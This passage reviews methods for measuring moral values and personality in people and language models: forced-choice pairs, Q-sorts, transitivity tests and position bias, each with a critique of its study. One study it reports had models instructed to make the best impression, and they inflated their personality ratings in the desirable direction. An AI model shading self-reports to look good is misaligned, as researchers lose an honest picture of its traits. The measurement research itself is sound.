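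Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, tested this by simulation. When all items were keyed in the same direction, Thurstonian scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits. Reliability was also too low in most conditions that resembled real applications. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019) advise that when respondents have a reason to fake, Thurstonian models should be used only for tests with many traits. A forced-choice version of the MFQ-30 would be a difficult case because it would have only five foundations and no reverse-keyed items.

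The model also assumes that each statement measures one value, that errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that a statement's appeal doesn't depend on the statement it is paired with. The last assumption fails if, for example, a statement about loyalty becomes less appealing when paired with one about punishing corruption.

### Pairs matched for desirability

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested whether comparisons make language models' answers harder to distort. Its questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits, not moral values.

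GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated the social desirability of personality statements from 1 to 9. The two models' ratings of a separate list of adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimization program then selected 30 pairs of statements. The two statements in each pair were about different traits, and their desirability ratings differed by at most 0.18. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.

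In the Likert condition, models rated each of the 60 statements from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice condition, they chose one of seven answers for each of the 30 pairs, ranging from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate. This graded format records how strong a preference is, but it reintroduces answer categories and the thresholds between them. Okada and colleagues scored the ratings with a graded response model and the comparisons with a Thurstonian model.

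Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented people with known trait levels. They answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress significantly shifted Likert scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With forced choice, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

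The forced-choice scores reflected the assigned personalities less accurately, but for most models the average correlation was still at least 0.5. Part of the loss in accuracy could come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

Part of the improvement may arise because the format cannot measure an equal shift towards the desirable end of all five traits, whether the model is pretending or really has a more desirable personality. In the published list of pairs, 12 combine an ordinary item with a reverse-keyed one, but all 12 involve neuroticism, the one trait on which a low score is desirable. In every pair, therefore, both statements point towards the desirable end of their traits or both point away from it, so an equal shift on all five traits would barely change the model's choices.

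The loss of level also limits how well the format can recover the assigned personalities. Given the correlations Okada and colleagues used to create the characters, about 45% of the variance in the characters' traits is in their overall level of desirability. A method that missed this level but measured everything else perfectly would correlate with the assigned traits at only about 0.74.

On a moral questionnaire, matching would also hide whether people generally put care above loyalty. To find care and loyalty statements that people consider equally desirable, researchers might have to pair a mild statement about care with a strong one about loyalty. The choices could then show only which respondents lean more towards care than others do.

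### Sorting 140 statements

In a Q-sort, respondents arrange a large set of statements in columns, placing a fixed number in each. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 140 moral statements and nine columns numbered from −4 to +4, with eight statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Respondents sorted the statements by how far each is worth prioritizing as a general moral principle. The quotas give every respondent the same average and spread, so neither a tendency to agree nor a preference for end points can affect the scores.

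Thirty-five people living in 22 countries completed the sort, which typically took about 44 minutes. Zheng and colleagues looked for groups of people with similar sorts and found three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Leaving out any one person changed the viewpoints little.

The quotas also forced people to put 56 of the 140 statements below zero, although most of the 140 are widely accepted. The instructions described −4 as "extremely unacceptable", yet "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society" is at −4 in the Empathic Protection viewpoint. That position can only mean that the statement had a low priority compared with the others. The names of the viewpoints are also doubtful. The statements at −4 in Liberty & Accountability include one that governments should not tightly control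 information and one that people should be held accountable when they benefit from unjust systems.

Twelve language models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and a program divided each ranking into the nine columns. Zheng and colleagues argue that benchmarks that score items one at a time can make two systems look alike even if they would prioritize differently when values conflict, so they compared how people and models arranged the full set of statements. The best match had a correlation of 0.37 on one measure and 0.18 on another.

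These figures are weak evidence for the argument. The study had no rating condition, so it doesn't show that ratings would have missed the differences. It also compares differences between people with variation across a model's ten runs, which may be little more than noise. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B received no score because they gave the same order every time, even though a constant order is clear evidence of a model's priorities.

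In a simpler check, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's average sort with the three human viewpoints. A model's highest correlation with any of the three was typically 0.14 and never above 0.33, so the models' priorities resembled these people's only slightly. The wording of the instructions could account for some of this difference. When they paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its new and original average sorts was only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

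### Testing whether choices form a ranking

A Q-sort always produces an order, even if the respondent has no consistent priorities. Separate choices between pairs of acts can reveal the inconsistency. If someone judges act A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of numbers can represent how wrong the three acts are. Choices without such cycles are called transitive.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for transitivity. It used one-sentence descriptions of acts that violate seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The acts were divided into six blocks, from most to least severe, and each block had one act per principle, giving 21 pairs. The models chose the worse act in each pair, in both orders of presentation. The researchers read the probability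 of each choice from the model's first token, with reasoning turned off.

This gave 60 sets of 21 choices, with 12 sets for each model. In 36 sets, a single ranking agreed with every choice, meaning the model gave the higher-ranked act a probability of at least 50%. Only eight sets met a stricter threshold of 90%. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be switching between several rankings, and 13 sets were compatible with that.

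Chance would produce far fewer than 36 cycle-free sets, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices have no cycles. But reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In Grok's first block, a man stopping his wife from leaving home ranked as the worst of the seven acts in one order and the least bad in the other, and the two rankings were almost exact opposites. A strong preference for one position could cause this, and so could an error in recording which act came first.

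When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, the instability disappeared. Four of the five models had a single ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an aggregation artifact. The table shows how averaging can create a ranking that neither set contains.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
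| First set | 90% | 60% | 40% | None |
| Second set | 40% | 30% | 90% | None |
| Average | 65% | 45% | 65% | A, C, B |

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matches none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues report the same for GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show the ranking from its averages in one of the six blocks, in both orders.

Averaging can be justified, since combining both orders can cancel a preference for the first option, and a model may reasonably rank the principles differently when the acts differ. But the average describes a pool of choices and may not be a ranking that the model applies in any particular case. The models may also agree because of the acts themselves. In every block, people had rated the violation of physical care between 0.8 and 1.3 points worse than the violation of loyalty on a five-point scale. The first block, for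 example, compares a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats with an ambassador who jokes about the stupidity of Americans.

Even perfectly transitive choices establish only an order. To get distances, researchers need a model of how preferences produce choice probabilities, and that model makes further predictions. In the simplest Thurstonian model, if A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the choices would still be transitive, but they would not fit the model's distances.

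Even when distances between ratings predict choices between single acts, the ratings of two acts may also not sum to the rating of a person who did both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, had ten models choose the morally better of two people and used the choices to calculate ratings with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. They rated 229 single acts, then 160 people described by two acts each. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the people's ratings. But in all ten models, people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong scored higher than people with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although the sums were nearly equal. A person with a 35-point lead would be chosen as the better of the two about 55% of the time.

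### Position bias, extra questions and lost levels

Researchers usually deal with position bias by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that this can make a model that ignores the content look neutral, just as reversing a rating scale can. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas and collected 20 answers in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, whichever option was labelled B, so each option won half the time.

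Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. A model with no preference would do so on about six by chance. When Won and colleagues used direct access with reasoning enabled, the number fell to four for each model. The instability that Wasson and colleagues found with reasoning turned off might therefore be smaller with reasoning on. Researchers can show the problem by reporting how often the choice changes with the order.

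A smaller position bias is common. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found a significant one in all 18 model configurations that met its criteria for this test. In the typical configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. The order of the ten Schwartz values based on ratings typically had a correlation of 0.73 with the order based on choices. Ratings and forced choices therefore give related but not interchangeable profiles. *GYROval* cites a survey methodologist's warning that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

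Comparisons also take more questions. The 30 scored items of the MFQ-30 form 360 pairs from different foundations, or 720 questions if each pair appears in both orders. A study can use only some of these pairs, but a choice between two options carries less information than a six-category rating. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, notes that it is hard to obtain scores that resist faking and are accurate enough for decisions about individuals.

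The loss of level matters most when researchers compare models with people. If a model chooses care over loyalty more often than Norwegians do, it may value care more or loyalty less, and researchers can't tell which from the choices alone. To tell, they would need to include an option whose strength was the same for every respondent. A fixed sum of money doesn't meet this condition, because people differ in how much they value it, and it is unclear what it would be worth to a language model.
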